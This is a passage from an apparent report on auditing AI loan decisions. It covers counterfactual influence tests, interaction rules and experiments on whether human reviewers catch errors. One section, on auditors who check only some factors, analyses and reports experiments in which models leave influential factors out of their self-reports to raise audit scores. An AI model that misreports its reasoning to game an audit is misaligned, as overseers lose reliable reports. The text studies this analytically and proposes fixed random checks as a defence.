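Here *M*(*x*) is the model's answer to the original input, and the replacement comes at random from a range that the tester has chosen. An influence of 0 means that no replacement changes the answer, and an influence of 1 means that every replacement does. The auditor estimates Δ*ⱼ* by trying *n* replacements and calculating the share that change the answer. The variance of this estimate is

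Δ*ⱼ*(1 − Δ*ⱼ*) / *n*

For a factor with a true influence of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.29 with 3 replacements and 0.06 with 60.

The formula treats the original answer as fixed. If the model approves Alex's unchanged file in 10 per cent of runs, a factor that makes no difference will seem to have an influence of 0.10, or 0.90 if the original run happened to be an approval. Taolin Zhang and colleagues used temperature zero but report no repeats of unchanged inputs, so some of the influence they measured may be ordinary variation between runs.

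The paper illustrates the measure with a hiring question. Candidate A is a 28-year-old White man with three years of experience who arrives on time. Candidate B is a 35-year-old Black woman with five years of experience who arrives five minutes late. The employer wants someone punctual and well qualified, and the model is asked which candidate is more likely to get the job. It picks A and reports how much each factor mattered. The answer stays the same when the tester replaces "White man" with "Asian woman", but changes to B when the tester removes the punctuality requirement.

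| Factor | Influence the model reports | Influence in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (race, gender, age) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Behaviour (lateness) | 0.7 | 0 |
| Job requirements | 0.9 | 1 |
| Years of experience | 0.0 | 0 |
| Wording of the question | 0.3 | 1 |

The researchers score a report by subtracting the average squared error from 1. The squared errors here are 0.01, 0.49, 0.01, 0 and 0.49, which average 0.20, so the report scores 0.80. The model overstated the importance of lateness and understated the importance of the question's wording.

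### What a small number of trials can show

The hiring example sets the influence of identity at zero after one replacement. A real audit would need many more. If a factor's true influence is Δ, the chance of seeing no changes in *n* independent trials is (1 − Δ)*ⁿ*. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for Δ gives the largest influence that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no changes, a 95 per cent upper bound:

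Δ = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials, none of which changes the answer | Upper bound on the factor's influence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Suppose the lender changed Alex's address three times, got three refusals, and concluded that the address played no part. More than half of possible addresses could still have led to an approval. To bring that possible share down to 5 per cent, the lender would need to try 60 addresses drawn at random from a realistic range and get a refusal each time. Testing one new address 60 times would show only how consistent the model's answers are for that address.

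Testing five factors with 60 trials each takes 300 runs for a single applicant. Taolin Zhang and colleagues used three trials per factor and found that their average scores improved little beyond five. Three trials are reasonable for comparing models over hundreds of questions, but far too few to rule out a factor in one person's case. An auditor could also spread the trials over many applicants to estimate a factor's average influence, but that average could be very low even if the factor decided a few of the cases.

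### When the auditor can check only some factors

An auditor on a limited budget might test only the factors that the model calls important. Taolin Zhang and colleagues show that this rewards a model for leaving factors out. Their argument assumes that the model aims for the highest audit score, as it might if its developer used those scores in training. The model receives a score only for the factors the auditor checks. If *pⱼ* is the reported influence and σ*ⱼ* is the chance that the auditor checks factor *j*, the expected score is

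−Σ σ*ⱼ*[(*pⱼ* − Δ*ⱼ*)² + Δ*ⱼ*(1 − Δ*ⱼ*)/*n*]

The first term in the brackets is the penalty for a false report, and the second is the penalty for noise, which even a truthful report can incur. For example, if a factor's true influence is 0.5, three trials can only give an estimate of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so a truthful report of 0.5 never matches the estimate exactly.

Suppose debt has an influence of 1 on Alex's refusal and address has an influence of 0.5. The auditor can check one factor with three trials, and picks it with probability proportional to its reported influence. If the model reports both influences truthfully, the auditor checks the address a third of the time, and the expected score is −0.028. If the model instead reports no influence for the address, the auditor always checks the debt, where the report is exactly right, so the false report gets a perfect score of 0 and beats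 the truthful one.

This argument depends on noise. The hiring example has none, because all the true influences are 0 or 1. By Taolin Zhang and colleagues' own formula, a truthful report there scores the same as reporting zero for every factor, so the formula doesn't support their claim that a score-maximising model would report all zeros.

Adding a bonus for each reported factor that the auditor checks encourages the opposite distortion. If the model reports an influence of *p* for a factor that had none, a bonus of *B* makes its expected gain from each check *B* − *p*². The model therefore gains from any false report between 0 and √*B*. In the hiring example, its best strategy is then to report an influence of about 0.39 for both identity and experience, neither of which mattered.

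The auditor can remove the problem by choosing factors at random, regardless of what the model reports. The noise penalty is then the same for every report, and the model can improve its score only by reporting more accurately. Purely random checks may spend much of the budget on trivial factors, so the researchers also propose a mixed rule:

σ*ⱼ* = α*wⱼ* + (1 − α)*k pⱼ* / Σ*p*

Here *k* is the number of checks, α is the share of the budget reserved for fixed checks, and *wⱼ* is factor *j*'s fixed chance within that share. The model's report determines how the rest of the budget is allocated. The table gives the expected scores for Alex's case.

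| How the auditor chooses the factor | Truthful report | Report that hides the address |
|---|---|---|
| By reported importance | −0.028 | 0 |
| At random | −0.042 | −0.167 |
| Mixed, with 10% fixed | −0.029 | −0.017 |
| Mixed, with 20% fixed | −0.031 | −0.033 |

In this example, the truthful report scores better only when the fixed share is above about 18 per cent, so 10 per cent is too small. Running ten trials per check instead of three reduces the noise, and a fixed share of about 6 per cent is then enough. Even with 20 per cent fixed, however, reporting 0.45 for the address scores slightly better than reporting the true 0.5. Only a completely fixed rule makes the exact truth the best report, but an auditor who mainly wants to stop the lender's model from hiding a factor entirely can accept this small inaccuracy.

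### Whether models respond to the incentive

Taolin Zhang and colleagues tested five models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families on four sets of 200 questions on social bias, school mathematics, reading across several documents, and common sense. The models' reports of what had influenced them scored an average of 0.965 in mathematics, where changing a number usually changes the answer, and 0.458 in common sense.

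The researchers first used the measured influences to calculate the best possible reports. When checks followed reported importance, the best strategy was to report truthfully on 63.1 per cent of factors and report zero for the other 36.9 per cent. Many of the truthful reports were probably for factors with no influence, where zero is the truth. Every report was truthful when checks were purely fixed, and about 98 per cent were when the fixed share was 10 per cent. These calculations confirm the theory but do not show how real models behave.

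The real models followed the incentives reliably only when the researchers stated them explicitly. Each model chose from a list of possible reports, including a truthful one and one with every factor at zero. When the expected reward appeared beside each option, the models nearly always chose zeros if the checks depended on what they reported, and the truth if the checks were fixed. When they had only a description of the audit policy, they chose the truthful report much less often and adapted far less to the policy. Over repeated rounds with feedback on their scores, the models shifted in the predicted direction, and the shift was clearest in the two strongest models. The researchers treat this as weak evidence about behaviour.

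The study therefore gives little reason to think that models in ordinary use leave out factors to avoid an audit. Fixed checks are still worthwhile because they only redirect part of the existing budget and also catch innocent mistakes. If the lender's model relies on addresses but doesn't report them, for whatever reason, an auditor who tests only the reported factors will miss it.

### Factors that matter only together

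Changing one factor at a time can miss a cause. Suppose the lender's model refuses anyone with either high debts or an employment gap, and Alex has both. The model would still refuse Alex if the auditor lowered only the debts or removed only the gap. Each factor has a measured influence of zero, but Alex would get the loan if both changed. The auditor would have to test them together, and the number of combinations grows quickly as factors are added. Ten factors form 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations in all.

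When the factors are documents, software can search their combinations. In *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025) look for rules of the form "whenever these documents are present, the model gives this kind of answer". A rule is valid only if it holds no matter which other retrieved documents are present. It is minimal if no smaller set of its documents also makes a valid rule.

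In one worked example, a medical chatbot retrieves five documents and plays down a treatment for Long COVID that clinical evidence supports. The search starts with all five documents and removes them step by step. If a set of documents fails to produce the bad answer, no smaller set within it can make a valid rule, so the software skips them. It finds one minimal rule, which is that the answer is wrong whenever documents 2 and 4 are both present. Neither document is enough by itself. If each had been enough alone, removing only one of them would not have changed the answer, but the search would have found two rules.

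Alex's file at the lender might contain the employer's letter, a payslip, the credit report and a senior officer's note. Learning that the application fails whenever the note is present, whatever else is in the file, would be far more useful than an importance score for each document.

The search needed about 500 model calls to find rules of this kind for ten documents, and in the worst case the number of calls doubles with each extra document. Random variation is also a serious problem because the rules allow no exceptions. A rule about two of ten documents has to hold in all 256 combinations of the other eight. If each run has an independent 1 per cent chance of a stray answer, a true rule will pass only about 8 per cent of the time. *RUBEN* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2026), which presents an interactive version of the method, warns that model variation may change the rules from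 run to run. An auditor could repeat each combination and use the majority answer, but this would take several times as many calls.

### Applications that could not exist

A careless change can create a file that no real applicant would send. If the auditor lowers Alex's debts to zero but leaves the loan repayments on the bank statements, the model may react to the contradiction instead of the debts. Deleting a factor is also different from changing it, because a model may reject an application with no stated income as incomplete. The auditor has to change every document that mentions the factor and check that the resulting file is plausible.

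A case from Taolin Zhang and colleagues shows how hard a test can be to interpret. Helen and John interview for an engineering job, and Helen does badly on the mathematics questions while John does well. Asked who is good at mathematics, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered John and reported that gender had no influence. Changing gender changed the answer, which the researchers treat as a hidden influence. But their edits for these questions swap attributes between the two people. If the swap gave Helen the good interview, "Helen" would have been the correct answer. Changing the interview performance also had no effect, which is odd when that performance is the only evidence in the question.

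Estimates of how much each factor influenced the answer depend on how the inputs are edited. When the researchers tried two other ways of editing them, these estimates changed noticeably, though the average scores hardly moved. An auditor who reports that address had an influence of 0.2 should therefore also say which addresses the test used.

Edits that should make no difference are a useful control. The auditor can reword Alex's covering letter without changing any facts and count how often the recommendation changes. Repeating the same input is a separate check, because *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) found that a model can become more consistent on one of these checks while becoming less consistent on the other.

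Requiring the same result for every wording can block recommendations that appear correct. In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) tested a system in which a model assesses the evidence in job interviews and fixed rules turn its assessments into a recommendation. An added check withheld the recommendation unless three wordings of the same answer gave the same result. On 216 synthetic responses, the check withheld 11 more recommendations, 10 of which had agreed with reference answers produced partly by AI. The rules stayed the same, so the instability came from how the model assessed the evidence.

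### When pass or fail hides an influence

Counting changed decisions can also miss a factor that matters. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) removed required qualifications from CVs, or added preferred ones, for 14 jobs. Fifteen experts in the relevant fields reviewed the edits, and their average agreement was 81 per cent. Four models then assessed the 210 CVs, with 20 calls per CV at temperature zero.

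For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave the original CV an average score of 72.0 out of 100. The average fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones. But when they asked only for a pass or fail, the model passed every version every time, so the count of changed decisions showed no influence from these qualifications. If the system produces scores, the auditor should ask for a score as well as a decision, because a factor that moves the score could reverse the decision for a weaker candidate.

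The result also shows a more basic fault. The job description listed the three missing qualifications as required, so an explicit rule would have rejected the CV. Asking the models to check each qualification separately did not fully solve this, because they noticed missing requirements only 26 to 87 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

All four models also chose the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second, and two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. An auditor who compares an original file with an altered one in a single request should therefore try both orders. Roy and colleagues also found that a model's stated reasons do not always match its decision, so the auditor should record both in every trial.

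### Predicting which evidence matters

Because these tests take so many runs, it would help to know in advance which evidence could change the decision. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict this for contract and eligibility questions. They made 6,913 pairs of cases by removing, reversing, replacing, weakening or strengthening one piece of evidence, or by making harmless control edits, and recorded whether the decision changed. The trained model then predicted, from the original case alone, whether any allowed change to a given piece of evidence could alter the decision.

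The model correctly predicted whether evidence was critical in 68.28 per cent of 207 test cases, compared with 63.77 per cent for the best alternative. Since 122 of the cases were not critical, always answering "not critical" would have scored about 59 per cent. The model's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on critical and non-critical evidence, was 66.61 per cent, where guessing would give 50. An auditor could use such a model to decide what to test first, but it is wrong too often to justify leaving anything untested. A version that was also given the altered case and the original decision did much better, predicting whether the decision had changed with a balanced accuracy of 90.83 per cent.

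If explicit rules combine the facts, the auditor can calculate the answer instead of predicting it. Haoyang Zhang and colleagues did this to produce part of their training data. They set one condition to satisfied, not satisfied and unknown in turn, kept the other conditions fixed, and calculated the decision each time. For example, if a benefit requires both residency and employment, misreading the residency evidence could reverse an approval but not the refusal of someone who has no job.

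The same calculation works for the lender's document-reading design. Without calling the model, the auditor can list the facts it read from Alex's documents, change each one in turn, and reapply the rules to see which changes would reverse the refusal. If only a change to the income figure could reverse it, the auditor can use all the repeat runs and altered documents to test how the model reads the employer's letter.

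## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

A counterfactual test may show that the lender's model refuses some applicants because of their address. The lender can reply that a loan officer must approve each refusal before it goes out, but this protects applicants only if officers notice the wrong refusals. Officers might notice more of them if they could see the evidence basis, such as the rule trace or the employer's letter, but experiments testing this have had mixed results.

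Reviewers are also prone to automation bias. An officer may approve a wrong refusal even though a payslip in the file contradicts it, or overlook a forged letter because the software raised no alert.

### Trust, understanding, agreement and error detection

Experiments on explanations measure trust, understanding, agreement, or error detection. Trust is how far people say they would rely on the software. Understanding is how well they can predict what it will do, or how well they think they can. Agreement is how often their final decisions match its recommendations, and error detection is how often they reject wrong ones. Only error detection measures oversight, because the reviewers' job is to stop wrong recommendations.

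Suppose the lender's software makes 100 recommendations and 10 are wrong. An officer who accepts every recommendation catches none of the errors. A second officer, who rejects 10 at random, will on average catch one error and overturn nine good recommendations, leaving only 82 correct decisions. A third officer rejects only the 10 wrong ones. The second and third officers both agree with the software 90 per cent of the time, so their agreement rates don't show which of them is better at catching errors. An auditor has to count the errors that officers catch and also the good recommendations they reject, because an officer who rejected everything would catch all 10 errors too.

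High ratings for an explanation don't show that it helps people find mistakes. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), where the task was identifying fake reviews, people rated explanations written by a language model well above highlighted words for satisfaction and understandability. Those ratings don't measure whether anyone identified fake reviews more accurately.

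Confidence can also rise without any gain in accuracy. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles in three stages. People were right 37.0 per cent of the time working alone, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but the explanation raised it from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

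More frequent overrides are not evidence of better oversight. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment by De-Arteaga and other researchers in which some explanations highlighted gender and others highlighted task-relevant information. People who saw gender highlighted suspected bias and were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI, but their overrides were no more accurate.

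### Visible reasons and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some people could see how it worked and others saw only its predictions.

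People who could see the two-fact formula were the best at predicting its output, so they understood it. But they were worse at correcting a serious mistake than people who could not see the formula. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, and people who could see the formula stayed closer to that price.

The later experiments suggest that the formula's details had probably distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. When people made their own estimates before they knew about the formula, those who then saw how it worked corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

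Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations on beer reviews, book reviews and law school admission questions, with about 100 people in each condition. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence score were right 89 per cent of the time. Highlighting the words behind the answer gave 88 per cent, which was no improvement. The explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

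Professionals can miss errors even when an explanation exposes the cause. In a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 hospital clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged the likely causes. They were 73.0 per cent accurate without AI. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 points with explanations that highlighted parts of the chest X-ray. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with explanations. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the highlights showed that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The explanations were therefore faithful in at least this respect, but they did not restore the clinicians' accuracy to its level without AI.

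In the trial, such explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by an estimated 2.3 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a 2.7-point loss to a 7.2-point gain. A moderate benefit is therefore possible, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

### Whether people read the reasons

An explanation cannot help a reviewer who doesn't read it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict which university students would drop out. The 283 people in the analysis made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases. To check attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling people to pick the wrong answer. Of the people who saw that explanation and had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 per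 cent missed the instruction.

The result probably exaggerates how careless people were. The hidden instruction came with the easiest case, where everyone's first choice was right and the AI agreed. People generally spent about half as long on a suggestion when it matched their first choice. An officer who already thinks Alex is a bad risk may likewise approve the refusal without opening the employer's letter.

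When the AI disagreed with people's first choice, they switched to its answer 48 per cent of the time if it was right and 34 per cent if it was wrong. Written explanations were especially persuasive to people with no experience of AI. They switched 77 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 73 per cent when it was wrong, so the explanations did little to help them tell good suggestions from bad ones.

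*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with reasons written by GPT-4. In the study, 47 trained tutors and 48 other people judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4's labels were wrong in 4 of every 20 cases. Adding written reasons made people more likely to accept the wrong labels, while highlighting words in the tutor's message had no significant effect on how often they did so. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved overall accuracy, and both increased the typical time per case from 6 or 7 seconds to between 10 and 13.

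People who saw no AI label still got slightly more than half of these cases wrong. Reviewers would therefore have made some of the errors they miss even without the software, and an auditor needs a comparison group working without recommendations to tell how many errors the software caused.

### When an explanation can add information

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, ask how much an explanation could help someone who makes perfect use of all available information. Let *R* be the best average result that such a person can achieve. They prove that

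*R*(case, prediction, explanation) = *R*(case, prediction)

whenever software produces the explanation from the case and the prediction alone. The perfect reasoner already has everything that went into the explanation, so it contains no news. Real people can still benefit, because they overlook things and make mistakes in arithmetic. If an officer has Alex's debt and income, a trace showing a ratio of 0.40 saves a calculation but adds no evidence. The employer's letter does add evidence if the officer had seen only the number that the model took from it.

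Before testing any explanation, Guo and colleagues recommend estimating how much better decisions could be if someone used the case information perfectly, and how much of that gain reviewers already achieve. A controlled experiment can then measure how much of the remaining gap the explanation closes. If reviewers already use nearly all the information in the file, a better explanation will make little difference. Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations brought no significant improvement.

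Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. They gave 19 students a model's answers to maths problems and asked whether each answer was right. The students judged 83.6 per cent correctly from the answer alone and 80.9 per cent when they also saw the model's working. In larger tests with language models as judges, rewording the explanations did not help, but it did help to add information from outside the explanation, such as inconsistencies with other attempts at the same problem or the results of a fact check.

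Cohen and colleagues found a clear benefit from giving people reasons for an AI's answers in one kind of task, law school logic questions. Eighty people in four groups each answered 10 questions, and the AI was wrong on four of them. People who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5 per cent of its errors. Those who also saw reasons written by ChatGPT-5 corrected 47.5 per cent, and those who saw reasons written by experts corrected 36.2 per cent. The group with ChatGPT-5's reasons also accepted more of the right answers, and its overall accuracy was 72.5 per cent, compared with the AI's 60 per cent.

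In a similar test with visual puzzles, written reasons did worst. People shown written reasons corrected only 16.2 per cent of the AI's errors, while those shown the probability of each answer corrected 37.5 per cent. That difference could be due to chance, as each group had only 20 people. The logic result also needs replicating, partly because the paper gives identical test statistics for error correction and overall accuracy, which may be a mistake.

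### Fairness charts in parole decisions

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested charts that warned people about possible ethnic bias in an AI's recommendations. The 48 participants, who had no special expertise, made parole decisions without help, with AI recommendations, and with both recommendations and charts. The researchers simulated the recommendations so that half were right, and generated the charts from random numbers.

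Decisions appeared to become fairer. The average difference in a person's accuracy between Black and white candidates was 26.6 points when people decided alone, 16.7 with the AI and 11.1 with the charts. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60 per cent. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts improved fairness, mainly compared with people deciding alone.

Chance could explain much of this improvement. Each person made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the charts, and chance tends to produce larger differences when there are fewer decisions. Someone with no bias who was right 60 per cent of the time would show an average difference of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues say they found no significant effect from the varying number of decisions in a simulation before the study, but the differences they measured are close to these chance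 figures.

They also tested whether the charts reduced automation bias, which they defined as agreement with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Agreement fell from 58.9 to 56.6 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Because half the recommendations were right, the share of errors that participants caught can be calculated from the published averages for agreement and accuracy. Participants rejected about 50 per cent of the wrong recommendations without the charts and 53 per cent with them, but with the charts they also rejected slightly more of the right ones.

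The table shows three of these experiments on the same scale. The figures for Daish and colleagues are calculated from published averages, as are the figures for rejected correct recommendations in Chen and colleagues.

| Experiment | What the reviewers gained | Wrong recommendations caught, before and after | Right recommendations rejected, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, logic questions | Written reasons | 28% → 48% | 38% → 11% |
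| Chen and colleagues, trained tutors | Written reasons | 34% → 25% | 21% → 16% |
| Chen and colleagues, other people | Written reasons | 25% → 20% | 13% → 12% |
| Daish and colleagues, parole | Bias charts | 50% → 53% | 32% → 34% |

The logic test was the only one in which people both caught many more errors and rejected fewer good recommendations. The rates can't be compared between rows, because the tasks differed and people in the logic test also had to find the right answer to get credit for a catch.

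### What seems to help

The written reasons may have worked for logic questions because they were easy to check. A reader can check an argument about a short passage using only the passage, but checking a description of a visual pattern can take as much work as solving the puzzle. A lender could make checking easier by showing the sentence from the employer's letter next to the income figure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which explanations with links to sources reduced overreliance, although few people inspected the evidence behind the links. Officers may therefore not read evidence that they have to open separately.

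Reviewers also seem to benefit from information they lack or have overlooked. The note about unusual apartments and the fact checks in Zhu and colleagues' tests both drew attention to a possible error. A lender could similarly warn the officer that the letter mentions a bonus missing from the income figure.

The evidence about expertise is less encouraging. The trained tutors accepted fewer wrong labels than other people did, but they also overrode more correct ones and were less accurate overall. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with AI predictions. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5 per cent, but this further gain was not statistically significant. Experts who already do well may gain little from an explanation.

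Reviewers also need enough time, but these experiments show little about how much. In the student study, people who took more than 20 seconds over their final choice were less accurate than those who took under 2 seconds, probably because harder cases took longer. To measure the effect of time, an auditor would have to randomly assign officers different amounts of it.

Making people judge first has better support. It seemed to help in the apartment experiments. Spillner and colleagues also cite research in which it reduced overreliance more than explanations did, although people liked it less. But it may make people stick to their first answer. In the student study, people who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change it, which helps only when that choice was right.

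A limited search found no experiment comparing reviewers given rule traces with reviewers given generated explanations for the same recommendations. The visible apartment formula is fairly close to a rule trace, and ChatGPT-5's reasons are generated explanations. But one study involved prices and the other logic questions, so comparing their results would not show which format is better. A trace should make it easier to find a wrong threshold, while a written explanation might draw attention to a doubtful sentence in a letter. Either could distract an officer from evidence the software never used.

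### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 policy documents and argues that most evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. It also argues that the policies create a false sense of security, because an agency can justify a flawed algorithm by promising that a person will check it, and then blame that person when something goes wrong.

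Green cites police in London who judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges overrule risk scores more readily, but often to detain defendants whose scores supported release. Training can reduce automation bias but does not eliminate it. Green also sees a contradiction in asking staff to find mistakes in software that organisations usually adopt because it predicts better than those staff.

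Reviewers sometimes catch errors, which is consistent with Green's claim that nobody should assume oversight works without testing it. Green acknowledges an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors, and accepts that reviewers can do better when they judge a case before seeing the tool's output. The logic experiment is a more recent example of reviewers succeeding.

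Another reply is that reviewers fail because organisations give them a badly designed job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work. Reviewers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which exhaustion can undermine), and the motivation to do the job properly. In the paper's workshops, people had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. A loan officer with a similar workload would struggle however good the evidence was. The workshops produced ideas for better designs but did not measure whether those designs help people catch more errors.

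Human review may also be worth keeping for reasons other than error detection. An officer can listen to Alex explain an unusual payslip, or use discretion that the credit policy deliberately allows. Green agrees that some decisions need human discretion and does not propose simply removing people. But if the lender tells applicants that officers protect them from software errors, these benefits do not make that claim true.

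Green would require government agencies to show that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. They would run experiments with ordinary people and then with practitioners, and keep monitoring after adoption. This is a reasonable standard for a lender too, since it chose the software and can arrange the test. A quota of overrides would be a poor substitute, because officers could meet it by rejecting recommendations at random. Even a successful test would not answer Green's objection that some uses of algorithms are unjust however accurate the algorithms are.

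### How to run a seeded-error test

To find out how many planted errors the lender's officers catch, an auditor could run a seeded-error test in six steps:

1. Define an error and a catch in advance. An error might be a refusal that the credit policy does not support. A catch might require the officer to identify the fault as well as reject the refusal, so that a lucky guess does not count.
2. Prepare the wrong recommendations, using real past mistakes where possible. They should include different faults, such as a misread bonus, an outdated debt limit, another applicant's bank statement and an unopened payslip. Two people who will not take part should confirm the right answer for each case.
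3. Mix them with correct recommendations. In Cohen and colleagues' main tests, 40 per cent of the AI's answers were wrong. Officers who met that many errors would probably become more suspicious than they are in normal work.
4. Choose at random which officers see only the recommendation and which also see the evidence basis. Both groups should get the same cases and their normal workload.
5. Tell officers that tests take place, but not which cases are tests. Keep the results away from real applicants' files.
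6. Record the errors caught, the correct recommendations rejected, the time taken, and whether officers opened the evidence.

The auditor could add a group that sees generated explanations and compare it with a group that sees rule traces. Another group could receive faulty reasons. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a 2026 study, did this by shuffling the reasons for recommended insulin doses in 10 cases. Experts checked that none of the shuffled reasons happened to be plausible, and the doctors did not know about the shuffling. If officers accept nonsensical reasons as readily as good ones, they probably are not reading them.

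### How many errors the test needs

Suppose each group reviews 40 wrong recommendations. Officers without the evidence catch 14 (35 per cent), and officers with it catch 18 (45 per cent). The evidence seems to have helped by 10 percentage points, but the 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65/40 + 0.45 × 0.55/40) ≈ 0.21

or about 21 points. The true effect could be anything from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 31, so the test does not settle whether the evidence helps. If the true gain were 10 points, a test of this size would have only about a 15 per cent chance of detecting it.

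Researchers often choose a sample that gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect they care about. The number of wrong recommendations needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the expected catch rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets the 80 per cent chance of detection. For rates of 35 and 45 per cent, *n* is 373, which would bring the margin down to about 7 points. A gain of 20 points would need only 94 wrong recommendations per group, but a gain of 5 points would need about 1,470.

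If one recommendation in ten is wrong, each group has to review 3,730 cases to encounter 373 errors. The auditor can reduce the number of cases by planting errors more often, but the officers may then become more alert than usual.

The formula also assumes that every answer is independent. In practice, one officer may be careful and another careless, so ten answers from the same officer contain less information than one answer from each of ten officers. If each officer reviews *m* wrong recommendations, the auditor should multiply the sample by

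1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where ρ measures how similar one officer's results are to one another. With 10 wrong recommendations per officer and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. Each group then needs about 709 reviews of wrong recommendations, or 71 officers.

Few lenders could spare 142 officers. A smaller lender could have every officer review some cases with the evidence and different cases without it, in random order. Comparing each officer's reviews with and without the evidence makes differences in how careful officers are matter less. The analysis still has to account for each officer giving several answers, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did. The auditor also needs a variety of errors, because 100 officers reviewing the same four mistakes would reveal little about others.

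The auditor should also account for false alarms. Suppose each group also reviewed 360 correct recommendations, and officers rejected 18 of them without the evidence and 54 with it. The evidence would then have led officers to catch 4 more errors but reject 36 more correct recommendations. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much missed errors and false alarms harm the lender and its applicants.

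A small test can still disprove a strong claim about how often reviewers catch errors. The officers in the example caught 32 of the 80 wrong recommendations across both groups, or 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent Wilson interval of 30 to 51 per cent. Allowing for repeated answers would widen that interval somewhat. If the lender had told its board that officers catch nine errors in ten, this test of 80 planted errors would be enough to disprove that.

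## Finding who can answer for the decision

Suppose a seeded-error test shows that the lender's officers catch only 40 per cent of wrong refusals. The rest reach applicants, so the auditor has to find out who can correct them. A complete rule trace doesn't help Alex if the complaints team can't open it. A complaints officer who can open it may have no authority to question the 0.35 limit, or may be unable to reverse the refusal even after deciding it was wrong. The lender is accountable to Alex only if someone holds the record, has the authority to question it, and can change the decision. These powers often belong to different people, and sometimes to different companies.

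### Five parties to one refusal

The auditor can start from the map of the decision path and name who is responsible for each entry. In the document-reading design, at least five parties may share responsibility for Alex's refusal.

| Party | At Alex's lender | What the auditor asks for | What the party should be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule author | The credit committee, and whoever turned its policy into code | The approval, the clause behind the rule, and all legal advice on it | The rule |
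| Model supplier | The company that hosts the model that reads letters | The model version in use on the day, and a log of updates | The model |
| Deploying organisation | The lender | The model's instructions, the stored documents and the supplier's contract | Whether and how to use the software |
| Reviewer | A loan officer | The file as the officer saw it, and past overrides | A refusal that has not yet gone out |
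| Appeal body | The complaints team, then an ombudsman or court | Past rulings, and what the lender did after each one | The refusal and, ideally, the rule |

The auditor should test these powers as well as list them, for example by watching the complaints team reverse a trial refusal or asking the supplier which model version processed a particular letter in March. Some powers belong to unexpected people. If the committee approved the 0.35 limit but a contractor decided that income would exclude bonuses, the contractor wrote part of the rule, perhaps without the committee's knowledge.

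The request for legal advice should cover drafts and advice on earlier versions of the rule, because people defending a rule may hand over only the advice that supports it. This happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

### Robodebt

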